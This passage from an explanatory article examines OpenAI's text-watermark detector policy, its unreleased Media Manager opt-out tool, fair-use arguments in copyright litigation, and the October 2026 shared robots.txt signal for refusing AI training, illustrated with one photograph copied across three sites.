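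The security argument alone doesn't explain OpenAI's policy, because the company accepts the same risk with its public image checker. The stronger reason for treating text differently is that a result might harm the writer. The watermark can't distinguish an essay ChatGPT wrote from one it only polished for a student, and a teacher may not appreciate the difference. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* warns that people may treat a watermark as a sign of wrongdoing, while writers with more technical skill escape suspicion. Restricting the detector reduces that danger but leaves a wrongly accused writer unable to check the result.

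A company can give the public limited access to a detector. Li suggested that wider access would need limits on who could use the detector and how often, along with guidance on reading the results. Meta's design can use two keys: a public key that lets anyone run a weaker test, and a private key that the company keeps for a stronger one. This would make the watermark harder to remove without being caught, but people could still misread a positive result.

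OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source. Researchers could then study the method and other companies could use it, but nobody could check ChatGPT's text without OpenAI's secret key.

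## What was Media Manager meant to do, and what happened to it?

OpenAI intended Media Manager to keep a creator's work out of AI training wherever copies appeared, including on other people's websites. It has not released the tool, and it does not appear to have publicly cancelled it or explained the delay. In October 2026, OpenAI agreed to honour a robots.txt signal that three other companies also support. The signal makes it easier for website operators to refuse training, but it gives creators no control over copies on other people's sites.

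### The tools that already existed

A robots.txt rule against one of OpenAI's crawlers, such as GPTBot, is only a request. A website's operator can block the crawlers more firmly by setting the server to refuse visits from the internet addresses OpenAI publishes for them. Both methods require control of the website.

After announcing DALL·E 3, OpenAI also offered a way to have individual pictures removed from future training data. Photographers had to submit each picture they wanted to exclude separately, with a detailed description, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers*.

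### One photograph on three sites

OpenAI has never published a design for Media Manager, only the description in its May 2024 post. The example of a single photograph can illustrate what such a tool would have needed.

Suppose a photographer puts a picture of a lighthouse on her website. A newspaper buys the right to use it and crops it for an article. A travel blogger then copies the newspaper's version, brightens it and leaves out the photographer's name. Blocking GPTBot from the photographer's site would not protect the other two copies.

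To use Media Manager, she would have to show that the picture was hers. Without that check, the blogger could register it, or a prankster could withdraw another photographer's entire catalogue. OpenAI acknowledged the need for such safeguards in its February 2025 response to a British government consultation (*UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary*, 2025). Honest claims can also conflict. OpenAI has partnerships with news publishers, and it said in May 2024 that it might train on content it received through them. If the newspaper had such a deal and the photographer objected, OpenAI would have to decide whose choice to follow.

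The tool would also have to find the newspaper's and the blogger's copies. A hash like the one in Content Credentials would miss both, because they have been edited. A "do not train" label in the metadata could disappear when someone reposted the picture, as OpenAI pointed out, and copies already online would not have one. Media Manager would therefore have to measure how similar two pictures looked and decide how similar they had to be to count as a match. A strict threshold might miss the cropped copy, while a loose one might match other people's photographs of the same lighthouse. Even if the tool wrongly matched only one image in ten million, excluding this one photograph from a training set of a billion images would remove about 100 unrelated pictures. Text, audio and video would need their own matching methods.

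OpenAI would then have to record the photographer's choice and apply it to copies that appeared later. Before training its next model, it would check the new data against its register and remove any matches. That check would have to cover data OpenAI had not collected itself. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing, describes training language models on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public collection of billions of web pages. A work can therefore reach OpenAI without GPTBot visiting the site. The photographer would also have to trust OpenAI to remove her picture, because the company opposes rules that would make it list the individual works or web addresses in its training data.

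None of this would change models that OpenAI had already trained. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in response to many examples, and does not store the lighthouse photo as a separate file that OpenAI could delete. OpenAI told the British government that models could not currently be made to "forget" what they had learned from a piece of data, and that objections should therefore apply only to future training. It trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset, so the photographer's choice could take effect in later models.

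Some creators objected to this limit as soon as OpenAI announced the tool. One musician compared the company to a burglar who asks his victims, after the break-in, which of their belongings he shouldn't steal (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*).

### The missed deadline

In August 2024, three months after the announcement, an OpenAI spokesperson said Media Manager was "still in development". This seems to be the company's last public statement about the tool's progress. OpenAI's series of product announcements that December did not include Media Manager.

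In January 2025, PetaPixel and BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* reported that OpenAI had missed its target. Both relied on TechCrunch's interviews, so they are not independent sources. A former employee told TechCrunch that the tool was not a priority and said, "To be honest, I don't remember anyone working on it." An outside collaborator had discussed Media Manager with OpenAI but had received no updates. A member of OpenAI's legal team who was involved with the tool had become a part-time consultant.

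BGR cautioned that these people might not have known everything happening inside OpenAI, but their accounts aren't needed to show that OpenAI missed its date. By December 2026, it was almost two years late if "by 2025" meant the start of that year, and almost one year late if it meant the end.

OpenAI did not mention Media Manager in its 18-page response to the British consultation on 25 February 2025. The government had asked how copyright owners should tell AI developers not to use their works, and whether the methods needed more standardisation. OpenAI answered that no machine-readable standard for AI training yet worked at scale, "especially at the level of individual works". Nine months earlier, it had presented Media Manager as a solution to this problem.

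Media Manager also does not appear in the unredacted text of two September 2026 court filings, one by OpenAI and the other, Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), by book authors suing the company. Those omissions are weaker evidence, because neither side needed to mention the tool to make its case. But OpenAI did not mention it in its October 2026 announcement about training preferences either. The company has probably dropped Media Manager without saying so.

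The work was difficult. Adrian Cyhan, an intellectual property lawyer, said that even large platforms such as YouTube and TikTok struggle with content identification systems, PetaPixel reported. He also said that copyright rules differ between countries and were changing quickly. These are good reasons for a delay, but OpenAI knew when it set the target that the tool would require new research. It could have released a limited version that recognised only close copies of registered images, or given a new date.

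### Who should have to act?

Ed Newton-Rex, who founded Fairly Trained, objected to making creators do the work. His nonprofit certifies AI companies that train with permission. "Most creators will never even hear about it, let alone use it," he said of Media Manager. He expected AI companies to cite the tool anyway to defend training on work against its creators' wishes.

OpenAI had the opposite worry about the British government's plan, which would let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners reserved their rights. OpenAI warned that if owners could do this collectively and "easily", most copyrighted data might become unavailable. It argued that only the richest companies, and those that already held a lot of data, could then train advanced models. OpenAI preferred a broad exception with no opt-out, under which developers would have to obtain works lawfully, use the copies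 only for training and take reasonable steps to prevent infringing output.

Both predictions could be right, because they assume different kinds of opt-out. Few pictures will leave the training data if owners must submit each one separately, but millions might if a photographers' agency can withdraw its whole archive at once. Making Media Manager work better for creators would therefore have brought OpenAI closer to the shortage it was warning about.

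European Union law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer) unless the owners have reserved their rights. In May 2024, Aviya Skowron of the AI research group EleutherAI argued that OpenAI was building Media Manager because of this law and the EU AI Act, Goldman reported. Less than a year later, OpenAI told the British government that the European system was not working well because there was no clear technical standard, so owners objected in different ways and developers struggled to tell which works they could use. OpenAI said a similar British system would require new legal checks for every training run, in a cycle of "verification, removal, and retraining".

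A company can offer a voluntary opt-out and still oppose a compulsory one, since it can limit the voluntary one to what it finds practical. But OpenAI would have had to check ownership and filter its data for Media Manager too, so its response to the consultation partly explains why it might have lost interest in the tool.

### Does OpenAI need permission?

Evan Everist, a copyright lawyer at Dorsey, rejected the premise of an opt-out, saying that copyright owners have no duty to "preemptively tell others not to infringe their works". He suggested that the tool might be more about public relations. OpenAI answers that training is fair use and that it respects owners' choices anyway.

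American courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. In its motion against The New York Times and other news publishers, OpenAI argues that it copied articles for a new purpose, to teach models patterns of language and facts about the world. News is largely factual, which favours fair use. OpenAI says copying whole articles was reasonable because it designed its models not to display them. It cites two experts on the market effect. One found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the other found that ChatGPT had not reduced traffic to the publishers' websites.

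The book authors answer that harm does not require exact copying, because a model trained on novels can produce new ones that compete with them. They also accuse OpenAI of downloading books from LibGen, a pirate library, and argue that it could have paid for licences. Two federal judges in California had already found that other companies' training of models on books was "transformative", meaning that it served a new purpose, which favours fair use. But one of them, Judge Chhabria, warned that AI training would usually not be fair use if it flooded the market with competing works. The American government has backed fair use for training in the OpenAI litigation, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation*.

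Media Manager would not determine whether OpenAI may train on a work, however this point is decided. Any opt-out OpenAI offers in the United States will remain voluntary on its part if it wins. If it loses, an opt-out will not be enough, because a creator who has never heard of the tool has not given permission.

An opt-out can still help a company in court, as Newton-Rex predicted. OpenAI's motion also covers ChatGPT's web browsing, which fetches pages to answer users' questions. OpenAI argues that publishers implicitly agreed to this copying if they knew how to block its crawler and did not do so. It does not make this argument about training, but a company could use the same reasoning to treat a creator's failure to opt out as consent.

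Opting out does not guarantee compliance either. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that GPTBot copied its websites despite instructions in robots.txt not to, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025). In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that ignoring robots.txt does not break the American law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, Sookman reported. The ruling did not decide whether the copying was lawful.

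### The shared signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic backed a common way for websites to refuse AI training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

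```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line of this robots.txt rule names a use, AI training, rather than a crawler as it normally would, so one rule can address every company that supports the signal. The second line disallows training on the whole site, and the third allows it for anything in the press-kit folder. When two lines cover the same page, the one with the longer matching path takes priority.

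This addresses one of OpenAI's 2025 complaints about robots.txt, that publishers had to know each crawler's name or block all unknown crawlers, whatever their purpose. Operators still have to add the new rule, because a general rule addressed to all crawlers does not count as a training preference under the proposal, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. OpenAI confirmed in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that rules blocking its crawlers by name will continue to work.

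Support is voluntary, and the proposal is still a draft, which the IETF has not approved and which expires on 3 May 2027. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so in early 2027. OpenAI said only that it aimed to start "in the coming months", while Anthropic had begun building support but gave no date. Google will also keep sites that use the signal out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, so publishers that refuse training by Google may lose some visibility.

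Meta had not committed to the signal by 10 November, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, criticised the four companies for backing the draft before the IETF had finished reviewing it. He also objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the signal "window dressing", because the companies have not promised to stop buying data from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. The concern about Common Crawl is a practical one, since OpenAI has said it trained on that data.

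The signal gives the photographer part of what OpenAI promised. Once the companies support it, she can add one rule to her website to ask all four not to train on her lighthouse picture, while allowing them to use other folders. She does not have to prove that she took the picture, because the rule depends on her control of the site. OpenAI had hoped that Media Manager would set a standard across the industry, and the shared signal goes further toward that than a tool for OpenAI alone.

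But the rule covers only her site. The newspaper could refuse training on its cropped copy, and the blogger on the brightened one, but she cannot make that choice for them. The companies have not promised to search for matching copies, so the lighthouse photo could still enter a training set from either of those sites. A photographer without her own website cannot use the signal at all.
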